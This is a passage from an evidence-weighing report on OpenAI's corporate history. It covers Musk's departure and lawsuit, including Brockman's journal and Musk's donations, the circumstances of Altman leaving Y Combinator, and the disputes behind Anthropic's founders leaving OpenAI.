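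No published document sets out the terms of a merger or what would have happened to the nonprofit. Brockman and Sutskever had already given a reason to resist one in their September letter. While discussing a possible purchase of the chip company Cerebras, they warned that Tesla's duty to maximise shareholder returns did not fit OpenAI's mission. On the evening of 31 January, Brockman told Musk that the best future would come from expanding OpenAI. OpenAI announced Musk's departure less than three weeks later.

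Musk's email of 31 January is the best evidence of why he left. He wrote it to the people concerned just before he left, and it stated the condition on which he would withdraw. His reasons were money, management and the competition with Google. He did not complain about being refused control or about being deceived, and he told them that he respected their abilities. He was still citing money in December 2018, when he wrote that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year and put its chance of being relevant without a dramatic change at "0%. Not 1%".

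OpenAI's January 2026 account fits these emails better than its December 2024 summary. The argument over control ended the for-profit talks in September, but Musk stayed on the board for another five months. Control probably still mattered, since a merger with Tesla would have put OpenAI inside a company he ran. Brockman testified that Musk "gave up" on OpenAI. He also described a meeting where Musk learned that he would not have control and stormed around the table. Brockman said he thought Musk was going to hit him.

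Altman testified that Musk's demand for complete control had made him "extremely uncomfortable". According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), he also repeated under oath OpenAI's story that Musk had considered passing control to his children. He mainly described the effects of Musk's departure, saying that people at OpenAI worried about funding and about what Musk might do as a competitor. But *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that Altman also said the departure boosted morale among employees who disliked Musk's "hardcore" approach.

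Musk's remark about being a fool shows that his distrust was genuine in September 2017, but it is less clear that distrust made him leave in February 2018. Zilis called the parting a "weird halfway breakup", and Musk kept paying OpenAI's rent until September 2020. On 25 March 2018, Zilis reminded him that he was still technically a director and suggested a one-line resignation effective from 20 February. Notes of the call Musk proposed for 1 February, or his messages to Zilis that month, might show whether distrust played a larger part than his emails suggest.

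### Brockman's journal

To show that Musk was misled, his lawyers needed evidence that someone had given him an assurance they knew was false. Their main evidence was Brockman's private notes, which they call a diary. Gonzalez Rogers quoted the notes at length in her January 2026 ruling, which FindLaw hosts online as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

In September 2017 Brockman wrote that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon". He also asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" These lines show that he wanted to be free of Musk and was thinking about money, but not what he told Musk.

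The 6 November entry is more important. Musk's lawyers quoted parts of it in a court filing, and OpenAI responded by publishing longer extracts beside the lawyers' quotations.

The lawyers began with Brockman's conclusion, after a breakfast with Sutskever, that "we truly want the b-corp". In the longer text, Sutskever had just said that his preferences were "not set in stone" and that he could be happy in a nonprofit. Brockman then wrote that it was "not super clear how we get there". In context, the passage describes a preference for a for-profit company rather than a settled plan to create one.

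They also quoted Brockman as writing that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if they were creating a B-corp three months later "then it was a lie". The added context matters most for this quotation, because Brockman next drafted what to say instead: "right now we have these concerns, we want to see the fundraising landscape". He was therefore working out how to avoid a false statement. OpenAI adds that "committed" referred to Musk's demand for board seats and an undertaking not to quit. That reading is plausible, given what Zilis said at trial, but Brockman did not define the word.

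The most damaging passage is still damaging when quoted at greater length. Brockman could not see them creating a for-profit "without a very nasty fight", and he predicted that Musk's "story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". He was imagining a future dispute, which he may have hoped to avoid by being more open, but he did call Musk's story correct. The filing ended the quotation before the words "just without him", which show that the founders' wish to exclude Musk was part of what Brockman feared they were hiding. Those words also suggest, less helpfully for Musk, that he had once wanted a for-profit that included him.

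Brockman wrote the lawyers' last quotation after meeting Musk. He thought it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without him, and "pretty morally bankrupt". Musk had just warned that nobody would give a charity the money OpenAI needed, but had encouraged the attempt. Brockman called this outcome "definitely the best this meeting could have gone". In context, he was rejecting a conversion without Musk, though his words also show that he had considered it and thought it wrong.

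OpenAI says that Brockman and Sutskever's preference for a B-corp "was not a secret" and that they shared it with Musk and his key staff. The entry partly supports this, since it records Zilis asking how they would raise billions as a nonprofit, but it does not record anyone telling Musk about the preference. According to the notes that Gonzalez Rogers quoted, they told Musk that they wanted to get more results in the nonprofit "and to fundraise there". This was true but omitted their preference for a B-corp. Days later, under the heading "our plan", Brockman wrote that "maybe we should flip to a for profit" and that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

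Brockman wrote of his doubts in his journal on 6 November, more than six weeks after Zilis's report, so the entry does not show that he was insincere when he gave his assurances in September. Altman's remarks on 6 November do not show that he had been insincere either. He told the other two that if they would not be happy with the nonprofit, "let's figure out the b-corp", but he also described his own views as weakly held.

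Brockman's later email, of 31 January 2018, is harder to defend. He wrote about trying to remain a nonprofit almost three months after recording that he wanted a B-corp. But he promised only to try, and he also mentioned Altman's work on a new way to raise money. His complete notes from September to January, and any record Musk or Zilis made of the November meeting, would show how much Musk knew.

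### The ruling of January 2026

OpenAI (2025) had asked Gonzalez Rogers to reject the fraud claim without a trial. It argued that the September messages were at most "expressions of present feeling", and that one of them was second-hand. It also argued that Musk had stopped most of his funding in August, before he received them, and cited his deposition, in which he said he already suspected his co-founders.

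She disagreed on each point. Under California law, a person who makes a promise without intending to keep it misrepresents a fact, which is his own intention. She wrote that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive". The timing of Musk's donations might affect his damages or the deadline for suing, but not whether the statements were false. And a person who suspects a deception may still be persuaded by reassurance. Musk had testified that he agreed to keep funding OpenAI once he understood that its nonprofit mission would continue.

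The best evidence against an intention to deceive is Brockman's draft of what to tell Musk, which the judge did not quote. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said the ruling confirmed "substantial evidence" of "knowingly false assurances", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). But the judge had found only that a jury could read the notes that way.

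Parts of the judge's factual summary are also wrong. She attributed Karpathy's "cash cow" phrase to Musk and placed it in the 2017 discussions. She called Zilis a board member when describing the events of September 2017, although Zilis joined the board in 2020. She also wrote that Brockman had assured Musk in an email to Zilis, but the email was from Zilis to Musk, so the assurance was less direct than it appears in the ruling.

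Gonzalez Rogers also ruled that a trial should decide whether Musk had attached conditions to his gifts. Musk testified that he gave on the conditions that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and be open source. OpenAI replied that its tax filings and audited accounts reported no restricted donations, and that Musk had access to them and never objected. These records are strong evidence against a formal restriction but weaker evidence against an informal understanding among founders.

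No court has decided whether Musk was misled. The fraud claim was no longer in the case when the trial opened, and the jury found only that he had sued too late, as AP reported.

### What the witnesses added

Brockman told the jury that he had never meant anyone else to read the journal, and that the entries expressed frustration and were not a concrete plan. One of Musk's lawyers asked how often he had rehearsed that explanation. The explanation fits much of the November entry, in which Brockman repeatedly changes his mind, but not the passage about honesty, in which he judges his own conduct.

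Zilis gave the most useful evidence about promises. Under cross-examination, she conceded that she knew of no promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit or not to create a for-profit subsidiary. She had carried messages between the founders throughout the crisis, so she would probably have known of an explicit promise. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Gonzalez Rogers called her a "conduit between Musk and OpenAI" and held that her relationship with him was highly relevant to her credibility. That relationship gave her a motive to help Musk, which makes her concession more credible. But she could not rule out a private conversation between the founders.

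She also faced documents showing that, after he left, Musk knew of the for-profit subsidiary and considered investing in it. He declined, but said he was "supportive in spirit", according to Wang. In October 2022, when he read that OpenAI might be worth $20 billion, he wrote to Altman, "This is a bait and switch". Altman replied that the change "feels bad" but that OpenAI had offered Musk equity when it created the capped-profit company. In messages to Altman that month, Zilis also remembered the offer and Musk's refusal. By then Musk could still object to how large and commercial the company had become, but he could not claim that OpenAI had hidden its existence from him.

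### How much Musk gave

The size and timing of Musk's donations matter because he says he relied on his co-founders' assurances when he donated. Published totals range from nothing to $1 billion, largely because people count different things.

| Figure | Origin | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | OpenAI's launch announcement, December 2015 | Pledges by all the donors together |
| $100 million | Musk's post on X, 2023 | Musk's claimed total, which is well above the amount he later gave in testimony |
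| Less than $45 million | OpenAI, March 2024 | An upper limit, which is compatible with $38 million |
| About $38 million | The January 2026 ruling and Musk's testimony | Money he gave through intermediaries, including rent |
| Nothing | OpenAI's motion, October 2025 | Cash he paid to OpenAI directly |

The most reliable figure for Musk's contributions is $38 million, because he and the court agree on it. The ruling on FindLaw divides it into payments of $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent from September 2016 to September 2020. Without the rent, the total is about $25 million, or roughly five quarterly payments. OpenAI received about $133 million in contributions between 2016 and 2020, so Musk supplied a little under 30%. His share was larger early on, and Brockman's notes record Musk complaining in November 2017 that he had not expected to provide 70%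 of the cash.

Musk urged Brockman to announce the $1 billion figure and offered to "cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide", but he never promised to give the full amount himself. When OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt pressed him at trial, he said he had contributed $38 million "in strict monetary terms" and had also given his reputation and ideas. Those might explain the higher figure he claimed in 2023, but nobody has published a calculation that reaches $100 million. Musk also bought Teslas for four employees as bonuses. Brockman accepted one but testified that he believed Musk was trying to influence him.

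OpenAI could argue that Musk had given it no cash because his money passed through other organisations. He first paid YC.org, a charity linked to Y Combinator. YC.org handled donations until OpenAI had its own tax exemption. He later used donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. Donors to such funds get an immediate tax deduction and recommend which charity should receive the money, but the fund legally owns it. Gonzalez Rogers held that this did not prevent Musk from suing, especially as the funds had followed his recommendations.

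Most of Musk's money came before the assurances of September 2017, so it could not have depended on them. According to OpenAI's motion, he had stopped the quarterly payments in August, a month before he threatened to withhold funding. OpenAI said in a 2024 statement, quoted by Electrek, that Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, then covered salaries and running costs. After September Musk paid only rent, including just under $10 million after he left the board. Those payments are consistent with his claim that his co-founders had reassured him, but he never resumed the larger donations he had made conditional on their commitment to stay.

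## Whether Sam Altman was fired from Y Combinator

In March 2019, Sam Altman stepped down as president of Y Combinator, the startup investor he had led since 2014, and he became OpenAI's chief executive the same year. Y Combinator presented the move as a change of role. In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board fired Altman, the Washington Post reported that Y Combinator had also asked him to leave.

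In 2024 Helen Toner, in a podcast interview, and other critics cited Altman's departure from Y Combinator as part of a pattern in his career. It supports their argument only if Y Combinator's leaders wanted him out because they distrusted him. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator and chose Altman to run it, says they simply objected to his running two organisations. If so, the departure does little to explain why OpenAI's directors fired him.

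### Altman's job at Y Combinator

Graham, his wife Jessica Livingston and two others founded Y Combinator in 2005. It buys small stakes in new companies and puts their founders through a three-month training programme. Airbnb and Dropbox went through it. Altman was in the first group with his company, Loopt, and became a partner at Y Combinator in 2011.

Altman succeeded Graham as president in 2014. Graham wrote in the announcement on Y Combinator's blog that the firm needed to grow and that he was "not the best person to grow it". He said that he and Livingston considered Altman the best suited of all the people they had met in nine years. Five years later, the couple still had enough influence to discuss Altman's future with him.

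Altman's jobs at Y Combinator and OpenAI overlapped from the start. Y Combinator's name, shares and affiliated charity were part of the early plans for OpenAI, and by 2018 he was designing OpenAI's capped-profit company while still president of Y Combinator.

### The announcements of 2019

Y Combinator announced the change on 8 March 2019. People Matters' *Silicon Valley Accelerator Y Combinator’s President Sam Altman to step down* quotes the blog post, in which the firm wrote that Altman was "transitioning to Chairman of YC" and had already "shifted his operational responsibilities at YC to other partners". The firm said he would have more time for OpenAI but would still share responsibility for Y Combinator's long-term success.

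Somerville (2019), in *Sam Altman steps down as president of startup program Y Combinator*, reported for Reuters that day that Altman was "remaining chairman". Her phrase suggests he already had the title, but Y Combinator's wording describes a new one.

Y Combinator did not mention any disagreement. This is weak evidence that there was none, since organisations rarely publicise disputes with departing leaders. OpenAI did not mention a serious disagreement with Musk when it announced his departure a year earlier.

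The chairmanship is harder to explain. Y Combinator later edited what its announcement said about it. On 20 May, ten weeks after the announcement, Altman (2019) wrote a post naming Geoff Ralston, a partner at the firm, as the new president. He said he would "of course, remain an advisor to YC" but did not mention being chairman. He described OpenAI as more exciting and more complex than he had imagined and said he was glad to focus on it "more fully". He would probably have written much the same whether he had left freely or under pressure.

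Neither of the later explanations accounts for the chairmanship very well. The firm's leaders announced a plan for Altman to keep a senior title and some responsibility, which is odd if they only wanted him to choose between two jobs, and also odd if they no longer trusted him. They may have offered the title as a courtesy, to make his departure look smoother. He may also have asked for it and then lost it when the partners objected, or he may have found that OpenAI left him no time. Dated copies of the March announcement and the partners' emails about the edits would show who dropped the title and why.

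### The newspaper reports of 2023

The Washington Post published its report shortly after Altman returned to OpenAI. Al-Sibai summarised it for the website Futurism in *This Apparently Wasn’t the First Time Sam Altman Was Dramatically Fired*. Three people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Graham had flown from the United Kingdom to San Francisco to dismiss Altman in person. One of them complained of a loose management style that was "all about prioritizing what's in it for me".

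Al-Sibai wrote that Graham had "fired" Altman and given him "the boot". The Post's own subheading said, more carefully, that Altman's mentor had asked him to leave. So part of the dispute over "fired" is about how others retold the story.

The Wall Street Journal gave a somewhat different account in December 2023. It reported that longtime partners were annoyed that Altman was spending more and more time at OpenAI and were losing confidence in his leadership. The firm's leaders then asked him to resign, and he gave up the presidency in March 2019. Graham told the newspaper that if anyone had "fired" Altman "it was Jessica, not me". He added that the word would be wrong in any case "because he agreed immediately".

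The two newspapers agree that the request came from Y Combinator, not from Altman. Their accounts of who made it seem to conflict, but they may both be right if Livingston raised the matter first and Graham then flew over to discuss it. Graham's calendar or travel records could confirm the flight, but not what he said.

The accounts differ more on the reasons. In the Journal's account, partners resented Altman's absence, while the Post's source accused him of putting his own interests first. Altman could have answered the first complaint by giving up his other job. The second is much closer to what his critics at OpenAI later alleged, but it comes from one unnamed person, and the published quotation describes no specific act.

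### Graham's account and the dates

Graham gave his fullest explanation in a May 2024 statement on X, which Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026) reprints. He wrote that Altman had been running both Y Combinator and OpenAI for several years when OpenAI "announced that it was going to have a for-profit subsidiary", with Altman as chief executive. According to Graham, Livingston told Altman that if he was going to work full time on OpenAI, Y Combinator should find someone else, "and he agreed".

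Graham said they would have been just as happy if Altman had found another chief executive for OpenAI and stayed at Y Combinator. "We didn't want him to leave, just to choose one or the other," he wrote.

Graham's order of events cannot be literally correct. OpenAI announced its for-profit company on Monday 11 March 2019, three days after Y Combinator announced that Altman was stepping down. Altman had already handed his duties to other partners by then, so the conversation with Livingston must have taken place even earlier. People Matters still called OpenAI a nonprofit in its report on the change at Y Combinator.

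Graham was writing five years later, however, and may have misremembered a private conversation as a public announcement. Altman had sent Musk the terms of the for-profit company on 31 August 2018, more than six months before either announcement, so the plan was not a secret among people close to OpenAI. He could easily have told Graham and Livingston about it too.

On 6 March 2019 Altman sent Musk a draft of OpenAI's announcement, and two days later Y Combinator published its own. Altman was evidently preparing to launch the new company in the same week that he gave up Y Combinator's presidency. This timing supports Graham's claim that the two events were connected, but it does not show that the new company was the only reason for the change.

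The evidence for the choice is weaker. Graham did not mention one in the remarks that the Journal quoted in December 2023. The reporter's notes would show whether he explained it to the reporter, who left it out, or added it five months later in response to the criticism.

Graham's claim that Altman could have stayed is also hard to test, because Altman never tried to. An email from before March 2019 in which Livingston gave Altman the choice to stay or leave would largely confirm Graham's account, while one in which she asked only for his resignation would contradict it. Graham says Livingston made the decision, so she is a better witness to the reasons than he is.

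### What the partners thought, and when Graham knew

Graham addressed the subject again in April 2026, after a New Yorker investigation of Altman. He complained on X about "yet another article" claiming that he and his colleagues had "removed" Altman because the partners distrusted him, and wrote, "No, we didn't."

But in another post Graham confirmed that some of the partners had been unhappy. Daring Fireball quotes his recollection of a conversation with one of them, which he says took place after Altman resigned. The partner told him that he and several others had disliked the way Altman ran the firm. Graham replied that Altman had assured him and Livingston that none of the partners were unhappy, which meant Altman was "either out of touch or lying to us".

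Graham later played this down. He wrote that every president of Y Combinator tends to say the partners are happy, because no president wants to admit to doing the job badly. Altman's successor had said so too and had also been mistaken, he wrote, and the founders had since learned to ask the partners directly.

These posts support the Journal's report that Altman had lost the confidence of some partners, but they do not establish that he lied about it. Graham allowed that Altman may not have known how the partners felt, and Graham was recalling what he had said in one conversation up to seven years earlier.

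When Graham learned of the partners' discontent matters more than the choice of words. If he learned of it only after Altman had resigned, it cannot have been his reason for wanting a change. But the Journal reported that the partners lost faith in Altman before he was asked to resign. Both accounts could be true if the partners kept their complaints from Graham or took them to Livingston instead. A message from 2018 or early 2019 in which a partner complained to Graham or Livingston would do much to settle the question.

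The two explanations may describe the same problem. If a firm's president spends more and more time elsewhere, its partners will probably be unhappy, and its founders may well tell him to choose. Graham could then be right that nobody wanted Altman out for dishonesty, even if Altman had lost the partners' support, as the newspapers reported.

### Whether "fired" is the right word

Graham and both newspapers accept that Y Combinator's leaders raised the matter with Altman, and that he gave up the presidency. Altman's May 2019 post neither mentions such a request nor rules one out. On this evidence, it would be misleading to say that he simply decided to move on.

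Graham argues that Altman agreed at once and so was not fired, but this is not convincing. People who lose their jobs often agree to resign, sometimes within minutes, because they know what will happen if they refuse. Altman's quick agreement is evidence of how he took the request, but it doesn't show whether he could have refused.

Graham's later argument is better. Suppose a hospital tells a surgeon that she can't keep her post and also run a private clinic, and she chooses the clinic. The hospital forced her to choose, but most people wouldn't say it fired her, because she could have stayed. They probably would if the hospital had already decided to replace her whatever she chose. So whether it's fair to say Altman was fired depends on whether Livingston's offer to let him stay was genuine, and so far the only evidence that it was is Graham's word.

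It is also unclear who had the power to dismiss Altman. Y Combinator described itself as a partnership in its March 2019 announcement, and Graham had handed over its leadership five years earlier. The partnership agreement would show whether he and Livingston could have removed a president who refused to go, or would have needed the other partners' votes. If they lacked that power, they could not have fired Altman in the legal sense, though he might still have found it impossible to continue without their support.

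The evidence supports saying, at most, that Altman was "asked to step down". That wording leaves the reason open, whereas his critics usually say "fired" to suggest he had done something wrong.

### The witnesses' interests and the missing testimony

Graham may have a large financial interest in OpenAI's success. Gruber (2026), who writes the technology site Daring Fireball, reported that Y Combinator owns about 0.6% of the company, which would be worth just over $5 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. The 0.6% figure comes from one unnamed person who knows several OpenAI investors, so it is only a rough guide. Graham and Livingston's share of the stake is not public.

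Altman's indirect stake in OpenAI through Y Combinator is better established. The AI researcher Gary Marcus wrote about it in December 2023, and Bloomberg reported that Altman confirmed it under oath at the trial in May 2026. Altman's departure in 2019 therefore did not end his financial connection with Y Combinator.

This gives Graham a reason to protect the reputation of OpenAI's chief executive. He says he keeps correcting the story only because it is annoying "to read false accounts of my own actions". But some of his statements do not help Altman, including his remark that Altman was either out of touch or lying. That makes his admission that the partners were unhappy more credible than his claims about his own motives, which nobody else has publicly confirmed.

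Gruber also found it conspicuous that Graham had not vouched for Altman's honesty. Graham may have many reasons for not doing so, and his silence in 2026 is not evidence of why he and Livingston acted as they did in 2019.

The interests of the Post's three anonymous sources are unknown. If they were partners at Y Combinator, they may have had a share in its OpenAI stake and therefore a financial reason to keep quiet. They may equally have had old grievances against Altman.

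Altman's own sworn account would be valuable, and the full transcripts of his depositions and trial testimony may contain it. Securities filings could help clarify whether he was chairman of Y Combinator, because American companies that sell shares to the public must describe their directors' recent careers. In March 2021 Altman co-founded one such company, AltC Acquisition Corp, which raised money to merge with a private business. Its filings from that year would show how it described his position at Y Combinator two years after he stepped down. If it called him chairman, researchers would still need to establish whether he had read and approved the description.

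### The complaints at Loopt

Altman's critics also point to Loopt, the company he co-founded in 2005 at 19. Its phone app showed people where their friends were. He raised more than $30 million for it, but it never attracted enough users, and the payments company Green Dot bought it in 2012 for $43.4 million.

Executives at Loopt reportedly tried twice to persuade its board to remove Altman as chief executive. Some retellings say that the board itself tried to remove him, which is less plausible because the board could have voted to dismiss him. Altman's supporters say the attempts were not serious.

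Both sides could be describing the same events. Employees may have complained forcefully to directors who saw no need to act. The directors kept him despite any complaints, but the complaints could still have been well founded. Investors may accept behaviour that employees find intolerable. The board's minutes, or a written complaint from the time, would show what the executives alleged and how many supported it.

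Y Combinator was one of Loopt's first investors, so Graham had known Altman throughout this period. Two years after Loopt was sold, Graham chose Altman to run Y Combinator and called him "fearsomely effective" in the firm's announcement. This is good evidence of Graham's opinion of Altman in 2014, but it does not rebut the executives' complaints, which Graham did not discuss there and may not have known about.

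## Why the founders of Anthropic left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021

A dozen or so OpenAI employees left to start a competitor, Anthropic, less than two years after Altman became chief executive. They announced the company in 2021. Dario Amodei, the vice president of research, led them, and his sister Daniela, another senior employee, ran the exit negotiations. People have explained the split as a dispute over safety, Microsoft's investment, the commercial release of the language model GPT-3, Altman's honesty, or control of research. Most of the evidence concerns Dario Amodei, and the others may have had different reasons.

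### What OpenAI announced

OpenAI (2020) announced Amodei's departure on 29 December 2020. It said that he and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a project that, according to them, would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Altman said he looked forward to "a collaborative relationship with them for years to come". OpenAI also quoted Amodei's farewell to staff earlier that month, in which he thanked Altman and said, "We share the same goal of safe artificial general intelligence".

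Jack Clark, who worked on policy, and Chris Olah, who studied the inner workings of neural networks, announced on Twitter that they were leaving too. Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Ben Mann also left around then, and a few others followed in early 2021. Not all of them count as founders. In October 2026, Fortune put the number of co-founders at seven.

Neither side mentioned a quarrel, but both had reasons to part politely. OpenAI needed to reassure its remaining researchers, and the people leaving had terms to negotiate.

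Two journalists have since described what the notice left out. Karen Hao, in the chapter *Gods and Demons* of her history *Empire of AI* (2025), calls the split "The Divorce" and treats it mainly as a disagreement about safety. Keach Hagey, who published a biography of Altman the same year, wrote much more about personal quarrels in a 2026 report for the Wall Street Journal, which To Vima republished. Hagey's unnamed sources were current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders, and some of them probably have a stake in one of the companies.

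### The terms of the 2019 Microsoft deal

The Microsoft explanation depends largely on one contract term. Tech Brew, summarising the New Yorker's investigation of April 2026, reports that Amodei argued for a "merge and assist" clause in OpenAI's charter, its statement of principles. The clause would require OpenAI to stop competing with any rival that came closer to building AGI safely, and to give that rival its resources. Amodei's notes show that the clause was his main safety demand during the Microsoft negotiations. As the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any such merger.

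The veto would have let Microsoft block a merger even if OpenAI kept the clause in its charter. Microsoft had little reason to let OpenAI hand its work to a competitor, because it stood to share in OpenAI's profits. But a veto over mergers might not have stopped OpenAI from helping a rival in other ways, so its effect would have depended on the exact wording.

It is less clear whether anyone deceived Amodei. Hao writes that he objected to Altman's "lack of transparency on the Microsoft deal", which suggests he was angry about how he learned of the veto as well as the veto itself. Altman may have hidden it, or Amodei may not have seen a late draft. The signed agreement would show what Microsoft could block, and the drafts and their cover emails would show when the veto appeared and who knew about it.

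In a November 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), Amodei said it was "False" that his group left because they disliked the Microsoft deal. He added that there had been "a lot of questions about exactly how we do the deal". His account is compatible with his notes, since he could have welcomed Microsoft's money and still objected to the veto.

The dates also support Amodei's account. He stayed for about 17 months after the deal and became vice president during that time. However, he had a reason to play down any objection to large investors. By September 2023, Anthropic had raised billions from Google, Salesforce and Amazon, according to Fortune (2023).

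### GPT-3 and the sale of products

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in May 2020 and soon began selling access through an API, which lets other companies' software use the model. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Amodei also denied leaving because he disliked commercialisation. He said his group had built GPT-3 and he was involved in selling it. OpenAI's notice confirms that he helped build it, but his work on the model does not show that he approved of how or when OpenAI released it.

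A memo Amodei wrote in his last weeks at OpenAI is better evidence of his views. According to Hagey, it divided AI companies into two kinds. "Market" companies, among which he included OpenAI, expected to improve the world by building and selling products. "Public-good" companies would do safety research and deal with the wider dangers and opportunities of AGI. Amodei thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

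The memo partly supports his later denial. He did want to sell AI, but he thought that selling it should be the smaller part of a company's work and that it had become the larger part of OpenAI's. The memo also fits the notice, in which the departing employees expected to do more research and less product development. But he wrote the memo while planning a new company, so he may have been making the case for Anthropic as much as explaining his objections to OpenAI. The full text would show whether he criticised the release of GPT-3 in particular.

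Hao describes a related grievance among people worried about AI's dangers, many of whom felt that Altman had taken their work and used it for something they opposed. Several of OpenAI's commercial successes began as safety projects, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Hao's account covers a broad group over several years, so it is not direct evidence of what Anthropic's founders thought in 2020.

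### Safety and the idea of selling AGI

According to Hao, Amodei and his co-founders "fundamentally disagreed" with Altman and other executives about how seriously to take the possibility of AI devastating civilisation. In 2026, Altman told the New Yorker that his "vibes" differ from much of traditional AI safety, Tech Brew reports. But in the 2020 notice, he had called safety "a company-wide priority".

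Hagey reports that Brockman and Amodei discussed what to tell the public about AI in early 2016, before Amodei joined OpenAI, in the San Francisco house that Amodei shared with his sister and her future husband, Holden Karnofsky. Brockman argued that AI's makers had to tell all Americans what was coming. Amodei and Karnofsky thought it might be unwise to broadcast the boldest predictions, and Amodei preferred to tell the government first. Brockman concluded that they did not want the public to know what was happening, and he later came to see this as a core difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. By Hagey's account, however, Amodei had argued about whom to tell first, not that the public should be kept ignorant.

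A more serious argument followed in the autumn of 2017. An adviser Amodei had hired proposed that OpenAI could help AI companies, and eventually governments, coordinate. Brockman saw a way to raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, which include Russia and China. Amodei thought this was close to treason and considered resigning.

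Accounts differ on the purpose of the proposal. In Hagey's version, Brockman wanted to include all these powers so as not to destabilise the world order. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Ronan Farrow, who wrote the New Yorker investigation with Andrew Marantz, described a plan to sell to the highest bidder and set China, Russia and the United States against one another. He said OpenAI's answer was that this was only one of many ideas it considered. Marantz added that one defence was that OpenAI's leaders had discussed giving the technology away, not selling it. The adviser's slides and the messages that followed would help show which version is right.

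These arguments are evidence that Amodei's concerns about safety were genuine and began long before Anthropic existed. But he stayed at OpenAI for three years after the second one, so something else must have changed by 2020.

### The fight over research

According to Hagey, Amodei's conflict with Brockman also began in 2017. At Musk's request, Brockman and Sutskever listed every employee's contributions, and OpenAI then dismissed 10% to 20% of its 60 employees. One of the dismissed employees later co-founded Anthropic. Amodei thought the dismissals were needlessly cruel. When Musk left in early 2018, Amodei agreed to stay only if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge.

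The next quarrel was about language models. Alec Radford, whose research had started the GPT series, was leading the project with Daniela Amodei. Brockman wanted to join, and Altman lobbied for him. Daniela offered to step down as a leader if Brockman joined. At a staff meeting, Dario gave several reasons for keeping Brockman out, including that Radford did not want to work with him. Radford was mortified that a senior executive had used his preferences this way. Brockman did not join the project.

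Dario Amodei also felt that Altman and Brockman did not give him enough credit. In November 2019, Altman emailed the board that Amodei would become a vice president, report directly to Altman and receive the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. He added that Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects" that his colleagues backed but Amodei did not believe in. If Hagey describes the email correctly, it is strong evidence that status and control were already in dispute a year before the split. It is weaker evidence that Amodei accepted the condition, because it is Altman's summary of their agreement for the directors.

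In March 2020 Altman asked the executives to review one another. Brockman accused Daniela of abusing her power by creating bureaucracy to get her way, and she answered him point by point. Altman had read Brockman's review beforehand and called it "tough but fair".

Late that year Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei insisted on reporting directly to the board and said he could not work with Brockman. Reporting to the board would have removed Altman's authority over him and made him answerable to directors who included his brother-in-law, Karnofsky.

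Sutskever described a larger demand in a memo he wrote for directors in 2023. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy read part of it aloud at his October 2025 deposition (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). He had written that Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and that Altman did not take "a firm position". Sutskever testified that he had blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. He thought they were unfair and that Altman should have refused them outright, but he admitted that he did not know exactly what they were.

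Sutskever's testimony supports Hagey's report that Amodei set conditions involving Brockman, but it does not establish that Amodei asked for Brockman's dismissal. "Could not work with" might have meant only that he wanted them kept apart. The two accounts may also refer to different occasions. Sutskever was not a neutral observer, because he and Amodei had set the direction of research together, and Amodei could have taken charge of all of it only by reducing Sutskever's role. Any written version of the conditions would be better evidence than either man's recollection.

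### Distrust of Altman and Amodei's notes

Amodei's distrust of Altman seems to have developed alongside these quarrels. In 2018, Altman promised Amodei that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. Amodei later learned that Altman had told the two men they could fire Altman if he did his job badly. These promises do not strictly contradict each other, because being able to fire a chief executive is different from running a company. But Amodei could reasonably feel that Altman had given Brockman and Sutskever much of the influence he had agreed to deny them.

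According to Hagey, Altman called the Amodeis into a conference room in early 2020 and accused them of encouraging colleagues to send the board complaints about him. They denied it. Altman said another executive had told him, so Daniela fetched the executive, who said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having named her as his source, and the Amodeis began shouting at him.

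Farrow gave much the same account to WNYC Studios and attributed Altman's denial to someone who was there. Only a few people were in the room, so Hagey and Farrow may have relied on the same person. The executive Daniela fetched could say whether she had told Altman anything, but her account alone would not settle whether the Amodeis had organised the complaints.

Amodei's own notes are the strongest sign that he distrusted Altman before they became competitors. He took more than 200 pages of them while at OpenAI, Tech Brew reports, and wrote in them, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that the New Yorker described memos by OpenAI staff, including Amodei and Sutskever, as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". That description covers more than one person's papers,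 so it is a poor guide to what Amodei's contain.

The notes are good evidence of what Amodei believed, but he was a party to these arguments and may have misjudged what Altman was doing. Tech Brew does not date the sentence about Altman. If Amodei wrote it in 2019, it would help explain why he left, but if he wrote it in December 2020, he may have been justifying a decision he had already made. The complete notes, with their dates, would show whether safety, Altman's conduct or Brockman's role troubled him most as the split approached.

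### How Amodei's public explanation changed

Amodei has criticised OpenAI more openly as the two companies' rivalry has grown. In his farewell he stressed a shared goal. In 2023 Fortune wrote that he had quit "because he wanted to build a more trusted model", which at most criticises OpenAI's technology. In 2024 he told Fridman that he had wanted an organisation that was "cautious, straightforward, honest", where people didn't talk about safety just to help with recruiting. He would not say whether he thought anyone at OpenAI was dishonest.

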